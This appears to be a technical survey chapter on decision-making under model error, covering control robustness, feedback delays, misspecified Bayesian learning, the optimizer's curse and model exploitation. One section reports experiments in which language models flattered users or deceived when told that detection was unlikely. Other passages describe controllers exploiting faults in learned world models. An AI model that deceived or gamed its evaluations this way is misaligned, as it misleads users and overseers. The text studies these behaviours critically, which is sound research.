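Steering twice as hard, with u = −2x, is 25 percent worse than the optimum when there is no current. But it is only 3 percent worse than the optimum for c = 0.5, and it brings the ship back for any c below 2. Mania and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between their rule and a robust controller that Dean and colleagues had designed earlier to handle model error. The robust controller's guaranteed loss is proportional to ε, so it is worse when ε is very small, but its guarantee of stability holds for much larger errors.

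### How much model error can a controller tolerate?

The error bound in the simulation lemma grows with the planning horizon. Bounds for predictive control have generally done the same, but *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that hold for every horizon, including an infinite one. A controller that keeps pulling the system toward its target also shrinks the effects of earlier errors, so they don't accumulate.

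Their result requires the model to be exact at the target. Elsewhere, the model's error can be at most a small multiple of the sum of the distance from the target and the size of the control. The result also assumes that, in the model, the controller can reach the target from anywhere at a limited cost. These assumptions exclude the worst case for the simulation lemma, which was a trap that the agent could never leave.

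Lin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, give an explicit threshold for model error. They track the total future cost that the model predicts from each state. In the model, this cost falls steadily as the controller acts. In the real system, model error can raise it. If that increase is always smaller than the decrease, the predicted cost still falls to zero and the system reaches its target.

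Suppose the model error is at most c₁|x| + c₂|u|, the cost per unit of time is at least α₁|x|² + α₂|u|², and the slope of the predicted future cost is at most L|x|. Then the controller is certain to work if

c₁L + c₂²L²/(4α₂) < α₁.

For the ship, α₁ and α₂ are 1, L is 2, c₁ is the strength c of the current, and c₂ is zero. The condition guarantees stability for c below 0.5. The ship actually returns for any c below 1, so the condition is stricter than necessary in this case.

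Lin and colleagues also bound how far the actual cost can differ from the model's forecast. That difference can be much larger than the loss from a poor decision. With c = 0.1, the ship's journey costs 11 percent more than the engineer expects, although no rule could have cut the cost by more than about half a percent. The shop that overestimated demand for kettles similarly chose a good order size despite a poor forecast.

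However, these thresholds can be uncomfortably low even for a controller that is optimal in its own model. When such a controller can measure the entire state of a linear system, the system is guaranteed to remain stable even if the actuators respond only slightly more than half as strongly as expected. John Doyle proved in 1978 that no safety margin is guaranteed when the controller must estimate the state from noisy measurements.

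Doyle's proof uses an example system with two variables and one noisy sensor. Suppose the design weights deviations 60 times as heavily as control effort, and the random disturbances are 60 times as intense as the measurement noise. The optimal controller then loses stability if the actuator responds just over 1 percent more strongly than the model assumes. If both ratios are 9,600, an excess of just over 0.01 percent is enough. Raising the ratios further can make this margin arbitrarily small.

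Mania and colleagues extended their theorem to systems with noisy sensors, where the loss can also scale with the square of the model error. This holds only when the error is below a threshold that depends on the system, and Doyle's example suggests that this threshold can be tiny. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the stability margins of each design.

### Corrections that arrive late

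Feedback can also create instability when it acts on old information. Suppose an agent corrects a deviation x at a rate k, but sees the deviation only after a delay τ:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

The deviation dies away only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If kτ equals π/2 exactly, x = cos(kt) satisfies the equation, so the deviation oscillates forever and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. With a longer delay or a stronger correction, the agent pushes hardest when the deviation is already reversing, and each swing is bigger than the last.

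Someone adjusting a shower faces this problem if the water takes five seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. If the bather corrects the temperature at a rate of 0.2 per second, kτ (the correction rate times the delay) is 1, and the water settles after some overshooting. At 0.4 per second, kτ is 2, and the water alternates between scalding and freezing. This can happen even if the only error in the bather's model is that it omits the delay.

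The fishery has a similar limit. If the fleet takes the correct 20 percent but the survey is out of date, small deviations from a stock of 50 follow the equation above with k = 0.2. The stock settles only if the survey is less than 7.9 years old. If the fleet takes the mistaken 25 percent instead, the limit falls to 5.1 years. An error in the growth rate that reduces the catch by only 6 percent therefore shortens the delay the fishery can tolerate by more than a third.

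Delay also limits how strongly an agent can counter a steady disturbance. If something pushes x upward at a constant rate d, the correction balances it at x = d/k. A larger k would shrink this error, but k has to stay below π/(2τ), so some error remains. To remove it, the agent must allow for the disturbance in advance.

### Errors that replanning leaves in place

The ferry that replans after every leg still lands 3 meters below the dock on every crossing, because each new plan leaves out the current. *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of replanning. The planner usually keeps no record of a recurring mismatch, so the same error can return in every control cycle.

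Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, measured this effect in a simulated agent that pushes objects toward a goal. The agent's model is a neural network that predicts a numerical summary of the next camera image. At each replanning step, they tried nine different actions from the same simulator state and compared each prediction with the true result. They averaged the nine errors to find the part that all the actions shared, which made up 43 to 79 percent of the total squared error, depending on the object's shape.

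A prediction error shared by all actions can make the agent miss its goal, even though it doesn't change the differences between their predicted results. The planner chooses the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal g. If every prediction is too high by b, the prediction matches the goal when the true state is g − b, so the agent steers to g − b and stops there, however often it replans.

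Niu and colleagues left the model unchanged but, after each action, subtracted its average recent error from all further predictions. The success rate rose from 48.7 to 72.0 percent for a shape the model had seen in training, and from 24.7 to 40.7 percent for an unfamiliar one. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a similar correction, in which feeding observed errors back into the predictions eventually cancels a persistent bias.

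But an agent that subtracts its past errors is relying on a second model, which assumes that those errors will continue. When Niu and colleagues carried the correction over from one attempt to the next, the success rate fell to 45.3 percent for the familiar shape and 16.0 percent for the unfamiliar one, lower than with no correction. The new attempt usually took the agent through different states, where the model had different errors.

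*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reports the same dependence in simulated robots and vehicles with hidden disturbances. The agents made three consecutive moves and could use the error in one prediction to adjust the next. When a fault lasted for the whole attempt, the adjustment raised success rates from 4–25 percent to 11–51 percent. When each move had a new, independent disturbance, the change ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 6. With no disturbance, the adjustment reduced success by 4 to 15 percentage points, because the agents were correcting for errors that would not recur.

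### A signal, in time, with enough power to act

Feedback can correct an error only if the agent receives a signal of the error in time and has enough power to act on it. The driver approaching a missing bridge at night may see the gap too late for the brakes to stop the car. Suppose the headlights reveal the gap 60 meters ahead, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the brakes reduce the speed by 7 meters per second each second. At 20 meters per second, the car needs 59 meters to stop. At 25 meters per second, it needs 82 meters, so it cannot stop in time even if the driver observes the gap perfectly from that moment on.

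Robots that replan only when an outcome differs from the predicted one have trouble with silent failures, in which nothing visibly goes wrong. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*. A household robot that wrongly guesses which burger contains chicken can heat and serve the wrong one without any step appearing to fail. Xiao and colleagues' robot treats such guesses as hypotheses, and its plans can include actions to check them, such as opening a refrigerator to see whether a plate is there. Checking takes time, but it may reveal the error before the robot serves the meal.

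An agent may also detect that something has gone wrong but be unable to fix it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three small language models on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a store's opening hours. One round of replanning improved their success substantially, but the main obstacle was carrying out individual steps, such as finding and clicking the right part of a page. The models often failed at this even when they had accurate plans.

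In the fishery, whether a closure can save the stock depends on how the stock grows when it is small. Under the growth formula above, closing the fishery always works eventually. A stock of 5 grows back to 50 in about seven years, and a stock of 1 in under twelve. But some animals breed poorly when few are left. Suppose the stock shrinks on its own below a level of 10. A manager who closes the fishery at 12 can still save it, but one who waits for another survey and closes it at 8 can no longer save it by stopping the catch alone.

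## What an agent learns when none of its models is true

An agent can use feedback to revise its model as well as its actions. Enough varied data will usually lead it to the true process if that process is among the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, the agent can only end up with a wrong model, and more data may make it more certain of that model.

### The closest wrong model

Suppose a bridge is quiet on 45 percent of mornings, busy on 45 percent and closed on 10 percent. A closure spoils cargo worth 100 points unless the dispatcher has booked space on a ferry, which costs 4 points a day. Without a booking, the expected loss is 10 points a day, so the dispatcher should book every day. But the dispatcher considers only two models of the bridge, and both are wrong.

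| | Quiet | Busy | Closed | Relative entropy from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Model A | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.084 |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.166 |

Model B describes the traffic badly but has the right rate of closures, so a dispatcher who trusts it books the ferry. Under model A, the expected loss from closures is only 2 points a day, so booking looks like a waste of money.

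Each morning, Bayesian updating multiplies the odds on A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B assigned to what happened. The logarithm of the odds therefore moves toward A by an average of 0.082 per morning, the difference between the two relative entropies. A dispatcher who starts with even odds puts the chance of a closure at 6 percent and books. Within about two weeks, A is typically three times as likely as B, the estimated chance of a closure is down to 4 percent, and booking no longer seems worthwhile. After about 37 mornings, the odds on A are typically 20 to 1. The dispatcher made the right choice before seeing any data, and now loses an extra 6 points a day by not booking.

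*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian observer's belief concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar theorem for families of models that can't be described with a fixed number of parameters.

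If several models are equally close to the truth, an agent's beliefs may never settle on one of them, as Berk showed with an example. Suppose an observer of a fair coin considers only two possibilities, a 25 percent and a 75 percent chance of heads. Each head triples the odds on 75 percent and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 in either direction is common, and it makes the odds 3^100 to 1 in favor of one answer. The observer will keep switching forever between near certainty in one wrong answer and near certainty in the other.

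### When actions shape the evidence

In these examples the data don't depend on what the agent does. But a shop learns about demand only at the prices it charges, so its choice of price also affects which model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a steady state for this situation. A strategy, which may mix several actions, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief satisfies two conditions:

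- The strategy is optimal given the belief.
- The belief considers possible only the models closest to the truth in relative entropy, when each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy uses it.

They proved that if the behavior of Bayesian learners settles down, it must settle on such an equilibrium, though it may not settle on a single action. Their main example adapts one that the economist Yaw Nyarko published in 1991. A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 on average and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales at price x are a − bx plus noise, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true averages lie on the line 42 − 4x, so the true values of a and b are both outside the ranges the monopolist considers.

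| | Sales at 2 | Revenue at 2 | Sales at 10 | Revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 68 | 2 | 20 |
| Best fit after charging only 2 | 34 | 68 | 10 | 100 |
| Best fit after charging only 10 | 27 to 30 | 54 to 60 | 2 | 20 |

After a long period at the low price, the monopolist expects to earn more at the high one and raises the price. Sales are far lower than expected, so the estimated demand line becomes steeper and the monopolist cuts the price again. Nyarko showed that such a monopolist can cycle between the two prices forever.

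In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging the low one in 35 periods out of 36. The best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3)x, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price. If the monopolist charges the high price less often than in equilibrium, the best-fitting line becomes flatter and the high price looks better. Charging it more often has the opposite effect. More generally, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) showed in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the frequency of an agent's past actions is central to predicting its long-run behavior.

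In this equilibrium, the monopolist's revenue averages 66.7, as the model predicts, although the sales forecast is wrong at both prices. The error costs only 2 percent of the best possible revenue. So an agent can fail to learn, and even fail to settle on one action, without losing much.

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows that the harm from a wrong model depends on its form. A worker faces a progressive income tax but assumes that each extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If the worker estimates this rate as the average share of income paid in tax, the estimate will be too low and the worker will work too much. With a tax of z²/4 on an income of z and an effort cost of x²/2, the worker puts in 20 percent too much effort and is 4 percent worse off. If the worker instead fits a straight line that can start above or below zero, its slope matches the true tax on an extra dollar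 near the worker's usual income, so the worker chooses exactly the right effort despite still being wrong about the tax schedule.

Data can also seem to support a false theory about the agent's own influence. An instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones, but each performance is independent of the last. A bad performance is usually below the student's average, so the next one is likely to be better whatever the instructor says. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises the rest, performance improves by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and falls by the same amount after praise. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean will conclude that criticism helps and praise hurts. In equilibrium, the instructor therefore criticizes even some above-average performances.

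### Errors that the agent never tests

A driver whose map wrongly marks a bridge as open will discover the error by relying on it, perhaps with serious consequences. But if the map wrongly marks the bridge as closed, the driver may take a detour every day for years and never see anything that contradicts the map. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent is right about the results of the actions it takes but may be wrong about the results of other actions.

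An agent can keep believing a false model even when the true one is among those it considers. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, studied a firm that chooses an amount x of advertising, which costs x²/2. Its sales are α + βx plus noise, and it doesn't know α or β. Suppose the true values are 30 and 10. The best choice is then x = 10, for an average profit of 80. But if the firm has come to believe that α is 51 and β is 3, it chooses x = 3 and expects sales of 51 + 9 = 60. Actual sales average 30 + 30 = 60, which matches its forecast, so the firm sees no sign of a mistake even though its average profit is only 55.5.

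The firm has to vary its advertising, x, to separate α from β. Each observation improves the precision of its estimate of β by roughly the square of the distance between x and the average of its past choices. A small experiment of size d therefore yields information and sacrifices profit, both in proportion to d². As the firm becomes more certain of its belief, it gains less from further information and stops varying x enough to learn the truth.

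Kaji and colleagues proved that this can happen to a fully rational firm that values what it might learn, as long as it discounts the future at all. If the firm starts with a definite enough belief near such an equilibrium, it will very probably stay there. Under conditions that hold for almost all parameter values, the firm can even know in advance that its best strategy will not reveal the truth. They assume that the firm learns only from its own choices. Data from competitors, compulsory experiments or accidental changes in advertising could expose the error.

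### Learning that makes decisions worse

Learning can lead an agent from a correct belief about its circumstances to a wrong one. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied an overconfident person whose results depend on both ability and an outside factor, such as the quality of a team. The person gets worse results than expected and, not doubting their own ability, blames the outside factor. They then adjust their behavior to suit their lower estimate of that factor, which makes the results even worse.

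Suppose, using the firm's sales equation, that a worker's output is 30 + 10x, where 30 is the worker's ability, x is effort and 10 is the quality of the team. Effort again costs x²/2, so the best effort is 10, for a net payoff of 80. The worker starts with the correct estimate of the team's quality, 10, but is certain that their own ability is 54. They choose the best effort, expect an output of 154 and get 130. To explain the shortfall, they lower their estimate of the team's quality to (130 − 54)/10 = 7.6. They then cut their effort to 7.6, get an output of 106 and lower the estimate again to 6.8.

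If the worker keeps re-estimating from the latest result, the estimate approaches 6. At 6, the worker's forecast of 54 + 36 = 90 matches the actual output of 30 + 60 = 90. The table shows where the worker ends up for different errors about ability.

| Error about own ability | Final estimate of the team | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 too low | 12 | 78 |
| None | 10 | 80 |
| 9 too high | 9 | 79.5 |
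| 16 too high | 8 | 78 |
| 24 too high | 6 | 72 |
| 26 too high | Below 0 | 30 |

In every row, the worker would have earned 80 by ignoring the evidence about the team. A final estimate b has to make b(10 − b) equal the error about ability, and b(10 − b) can't exceed 25. If the worker overestimates their ability by more than 25, no positive estimate of the team explains the results, so the estimate keeps falling until the worker gives up. In the last row this takes 14 revisions, and the estimate falls slowly enough in the middle that the worker might think it was leveling off.

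An underconfident worker gets better results than expected, credits the team and works too hard, but the extra effort brings the worker's estimate of the team back toward the truth. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of error self-limiting and not very harmful.

Experiments support the theory at least partly. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), overconfident subjects reduced their effort as they learned, and their beliefs about the accuracy of the person marking their work got worse. Underconfident subjects showed no effect. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* also reports that letting biased people experiment and gather information was sometimes counterproductive.

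### A policy that shifts its own evidence

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behavior to the new policy. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, applies to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Thomas Sargent's book *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) analyzes a government that fits a Phillips curve to past data and uses it to choose an inflation rate. Esponda and Pouzo restate Sargent's example.

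In their model, only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government minimizes the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment, but it thinks that unemployment depends on total inflation, not just the unexpected part.

If the public expects no inflation, the data follow the line U = 6 − 0.5e, where U is unemployment and e is inflation. The government chooses 2.4 percent inflation and unemployment falls to 4.8 percent, so the policy appears to work. But once the public expects 2.4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 percent and the line shifts up to U = 7.2 − 0.5e. On this line the best choice is 2.88 percent inflation. The process ends with 3 percent inflation and 6 percent unemployment, which is worse than the same unemployment with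 no inflation.

The government's estimated line is now U = 7.5 − 0.5e. It fits the data perfectly and implies that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 7.5 percent. Unemployment would rise to that level at first, but it would return to 6 percent once the public expected stable prices.

Esponda and Pouzo point out that a government will choose the same 3 percent even if it knows that only surprises matter, as long as it takes the public's expectations as given. To do better, it also has to recognize that its policy determines those expectations and commit credibly to low inflation.

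### When does the agent notice?

So far, the agents have kept the same set of models whatever happened. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that also considers a rival model. The agent uses its current model to form beliefs and choose actions, but switches to the rival if the observed data are sufficiently more likely under the rival, for example 20 times as likely.

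With this rule, the dispatcher at the bridge would abandon model A if somebody suggested the true probabilities. The evidence against A grows by 0.084 per morning, so it typically takes about 36 mornings to reach a factor of 20. The driver who never visits the reopened bridge gets no such evidence, because the wrong map and a correct one predict the same experiences on the detour.

Ba proved that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model might settle into. A model survives if there is a positive probability that, from some point on, the agent always uses it. Survival also requires the agent to start with a sufficiently definite belief. If its belief is more spread out, some rival will certainly make it abandon the model.

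A wrong model can be replaced even if the agent considers only small changes to it. If the agent will consider any nearby model, one that doesn't fit perfectly is always vulnerable, because mixing in a little of the truth improves the fit. But agents often consider only changes within a familiar family. A seller who believes that demand is a straight line may try other straight lines but never a curve. A poorly fitting model can then survive if no small adjustment within the family fits better.

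An agent that considers many rival models at once faces the opposite problem. If their number is unlimited, one may fit chance patterns in the data so well that the agent abandons even a true model. Ba found that the earlier results still hold if the number of rivals is limited and the threshold for switching is high enough. Lanzani proposed that the agent instead keep its models but trust them less as unexplained evidence accumulates.

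Ba used these results to explain why some biases last longer than others. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so never discover their mistake, whereas extremely optimistic ones trade and gradually learn what the market is like. Overconfidence is also more likely to last than underconfidence, because it leads to mistaken beliefs that reinforce themselves.

### Four long-run outcomes

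*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies every possible long-run outcome for an agent with two models and two actions. In their analysis, the agent uses Thompson sampling, a common learning method in online pricing and advertising. At each step, the agent draws a model at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true, so it keeps experimenting as long as it is uncertain.

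If both models recommend the same action, the agent takes it whichever model it comes to believe. If they disagree, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data that each action produces. Dai and colleagues applied this to a firm that is unsure of the size of its market and may also be wrong about how strongly customers react to price.

For example, suppose a firm's optimistic model predicts average sales of 12 − p at price p, and its pessimistic model predicts 8 − p. Revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the optimistic model and 4 under the pessimistic one. The firm initially considers the two models equally likely, and sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.

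| True average sales | Sales at 4 | Sales at 6 | Long-run result | Average revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − p | 8 | 6 | Settles on the optimistic model, which is correct | 0 |
| 17 − 2p | 9 | 5 | Settles on the optimistic model, which is wrong | 6 |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 5.5 | 4.5 | Settles on either model, with equal chances | 0 or 5 |
| 15 − 2p | 7 | 3 | Never settles, and charges each price half the time | 5 |

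The last column compares the firm's revenue with what it would earn from the better of the two prices. In the second row, the optimistic model is closer to the truth at both prices, so the evidence always favors it. But customers are more sensitive to price than either model predicts, and the firm earns 30 at the high price when it could earn 36 at the low one.

In the third row, each price produces data that favor the model that led the firm to charge it. At a price of 6, sales of 4.5 are closer to the optimistic forecast of 6 than to the pessimistic forecast of 2. At a price of 4, sales of 5.5 are closer to the pessimistic forecast of 4 than to the optimistic forecast of 8. Early luck determines which model the firm settles on, and the firm then charges the price that is best under that model forever. In the fourth row, each price produces evidence against the model that led the firm to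 charge it, so the firm keeps switching between models even with unlimited data.

With more than two models, these patterns can combine. Dai and colleagues expect that as the number of models grows, the agent will more often eliminate all but one or a few. An agent that fails to settle does not always perform much worse. In an earlier version of this work, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) simulated an agent that assumed a smooth, single-peaked reward curve when the true curve had a dip at its peak. The agent's best estimates did not converge to a single point, but its average regret remained bounded, and Dai judged this regret fairly robust compared with that of a correctly specified agent.

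### Do language models get stuck in the same way?

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain why language models flatter users, make up facts and deceive. They argue that these behaviors can be optimal given a wrong model of the world, and can therefore persist even when developers reward honesty. They recommend limiting what a system can believe rather than only changing its rewards.

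The researchers tested models from six families, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. In one experiment, a model repeatedly chose between agreeing with a user's factual error and correcting it, and could see the results of its last ten choices. The researchers varied how often each choice was rewarded. The models were reliably honest only when honesty was rewarded more than half the time and agreement less than half. A model often stuck with its first choice when both were usually rewarded, and kept switching when both usually went unrewarded. The theory predicts these results, but so does the much simpler rule of repeating choices that are rewarded and dropping those that aren't.

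In another experiment, honesty earned 10 points, while deception earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was caught. Deception therefore had the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught was below 45 percent. The researchers used written instructions to make each model believe that this chance was very low, very high or somewhere between 10 and 60 percent. Models led to believe it was very low deceived almost every time, even when they were almost certain to get caught. Models led to believe it was very high almost never deceived, even when there was no risk at all. Models given the 10 to 60 percent range deceived less as the real risk rose, but often continued to deceive when it was above 45 percent.

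The overconfident models resemble the monopolist who can't consider a slope above 3.5, because no number of failures can push their belief past the limit. But here the researchers supplied the limit. Each trial lasted only 50 steps, and the models learned from the text in their context, with no change to their parameters. The experiment therefore shows that instructions about risk can outweigh a short record of failures, but not that ordinary training gives language models such fixed beliefs, which the explanation of real flattery and deception would require.

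## How optimization favours actions whose value the model overstates

A model whose errors average out to zero can still mislead an agent that uses it to choose. If the agent evaluates one option picked at random, it is as likely to overestimate the value as to underestimate it. If it evaluates a hundred options and takes the one that looks best, it will probably take one that the model overestimates, because an option is more likely to look best when its value is overestimated. The effect gets stronger as the agent compares more options.

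### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 and gets zero. The average highest estimate rises to about 1.5 with 10 options, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.2 with 1,000.

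The bias doesn't depend on the options being equal. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, and let Vᵢ be an estimate that is right on average. Then

E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ] = max μᵢ.

The left side is the average value of the highest estimate, and the right side is the true value of the best option, which no choice can exceed. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same inequality to explain why a decision fitted to past data usually does worse on new data.

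The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on estimation errors. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, if the true values of three options are 1 apart, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time and gets on average 0.54 less than it expected. If they are 3 apart, it picks the best one 98 percent of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.07. The original paper gave a shortfall of 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of an error in the simulation.

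Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes an agent too optimistic about its choice but doesn't necessarily make the choice bad. If all the options are worth zero, the agent loses nothing by picking any of them. The optimism does harm when the agent acts on the inflated estimate, for example by paying for the option. Suppose a firm will pay 2 for any project that looks worth more than 2, and every project is actually worthless. If the firm evaluates one project, it has a 2 percent chance of wasting its money. If it evaluates 100, it has a 90 percent chance of wasting money on at least one.

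### Correcting the estimates

An agent can remove the bias if it knows enough about the options and about its own errors. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. Each estimate V is the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value given the estimate is the average of m and V, weighted by 1/τ² and 1/σ²:

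(m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The agent therefore moves each estimate toward the mean, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage. If m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the agent halves every estimate. With 100 options, the highest raw estimate averages 3.5, and the option with that estimate is worth 1.8 on average, which matches the halved estimate. Picking the option with the highest corrected estimate adds no bias, because the correction already accounts for every estimate the choice depends on.

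Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the estimates if they are all equally reliable, but otherwise it can change which action is chosen. Suppose a bold plan has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and a modest plan has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. With the same m and τ, the bold plan's estimate shrinks to 0.6 and the modest plan's to 1.6.

The agent needs to know the average and spread of the true values, the size of the error in each estimate, and whether the errors are related. If it believes the spread, τ, is 2 when it is really 1, it keeps 80 percent of each estimate instead of half, and expects 2.8 from an option worth 1.8.

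A company that runs thousands of similar experiments can learn these quantities from its records. Meta, for example, tests product changes on random groups of users and launches the ones that look best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Meta that estimates the prior from data and adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment. In simulations and in tests at Meta, it reduced the bias more than existing methods. An earlier version of the paper (2025) acknowledged that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value accurately or to minimize regret.

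Few decision-makers have such records. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing which projects to fund, argues that the Bayesian correction is often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. The objection seems right about the size of the correction, but it is a weaker objection to correcting downward at all, since an agent that can't say how much to discount its best-looking option still has reason to discount it.

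### Plans that work only inside the model

A planner can compare far more options than a person can. Four possible actions at each of ten steps give more than a million plans. Similar plans have similar errors, so a million plans produce less bias than a million independent estimates would. But the errors are also partly systematic, because a model trained on data tends to be least accurate where it had few examples. A search may end up there because no data rule out a high score. When a planner prefers an action or policy because the model overstates its value, this is called model exploitation.

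In a well-known example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario of the video game Doom where the player must dodge monsters' fireballs. They trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

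In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all, or that put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks depended on faults in the imitation and did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then raised the imitation's temperature, a setting that makes its predictions more random, so that the controller could not rely on any precise trick.

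| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the imitation never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any policy earned a nearly perfect score, so the controller learned nothing useful. The high scores came more from this omission than from clever exploitation by the controller. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the imitation, but at 1.30 the imitation had become too hard to learn from. The best temperature was identified from scores in the real game, so an agent that can't run real trials would have to guess it.

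Later systems have the same weakness. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained robot policies inside learned video models. In several comparison runs, the policies drifted toward actions that earned high rewards in the model but made little sense in reality, and real success rates fell while predicted ones rose. Small errors in predicted depth or contact were enough to cause this, because they could make a near miss appear as a successful grasp in the model.

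### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives model exploitation an exact definition. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In other words, the model ranks the worse policy above the better one. The definition does not require any agent to find the pair.

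The paper proves that such reversals are unavoidable when the set of policies includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. The only exceptions are a model that ranks all policies exactly as reality does and a case in which all policies have the same value. The theorem therefore rules out a cruder but safe model that treats some unequal policies as equal but never ranks a worse one above a better one. It applies even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. Reversals can sometimes be avoided when the agent chooses from a short list of policies, but the paper gives no general conditions for when this is possible.

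The proof relies on gradients. A policy with two adjustable probabilities is like a point on a map, where height represents value. The true values form one landscape and the model's values another. If the direction of steepest ascent at a point differs between the two landscapes, some small steps from that point lead uphill in the model but downhill in reality. When the two directions are 10 degrees apart, this happens for one in 36 of the possible step directions, and the opposite happens for another one in 36. Such disagreements are impossible only if the directions of steepest ascent coincide everywhere, in which case the two landscapes rank all policies identically.

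This picture also explains why a little optimization may help even when a lot does harm. At first, climbing the model's landscape usually means climbing the true one too. But the model's landscape may still slope upward at the true summit, and an agent that keeps climbing from there raises the predicted value while lowering the real one.

A reversal may still be trivial. The driver who took the coast road because the model predicted it would be a minute faster arrived one minute late. The theorem shows that reversals exist, but it gives no lower limit on their size and doesn't show that a planner will encounter them.

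### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To exclude trivial cases, the paper also defines ε-exploitability, which requires the policy π to be better than π′ by more than a tolerance ε in reality, and worse by more than ε in the model.

Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let h be the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 that the model gets exactly right, Lobel and Parr's bound from the simulation lemma becomes

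B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If two policies trade places by more than ε in both rankings, the model's errors about them must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then exceed ε, which is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the longest horizon that is guaranteed to be safe:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces 1 percent of the probability (δ = 0.01) allows a horizon of 11 steps, and reducing that to 0.01 percent (δ = 0.0001) allows 101. The model must become a hundred times more accurate for the agent to look about ten times as far ahead.

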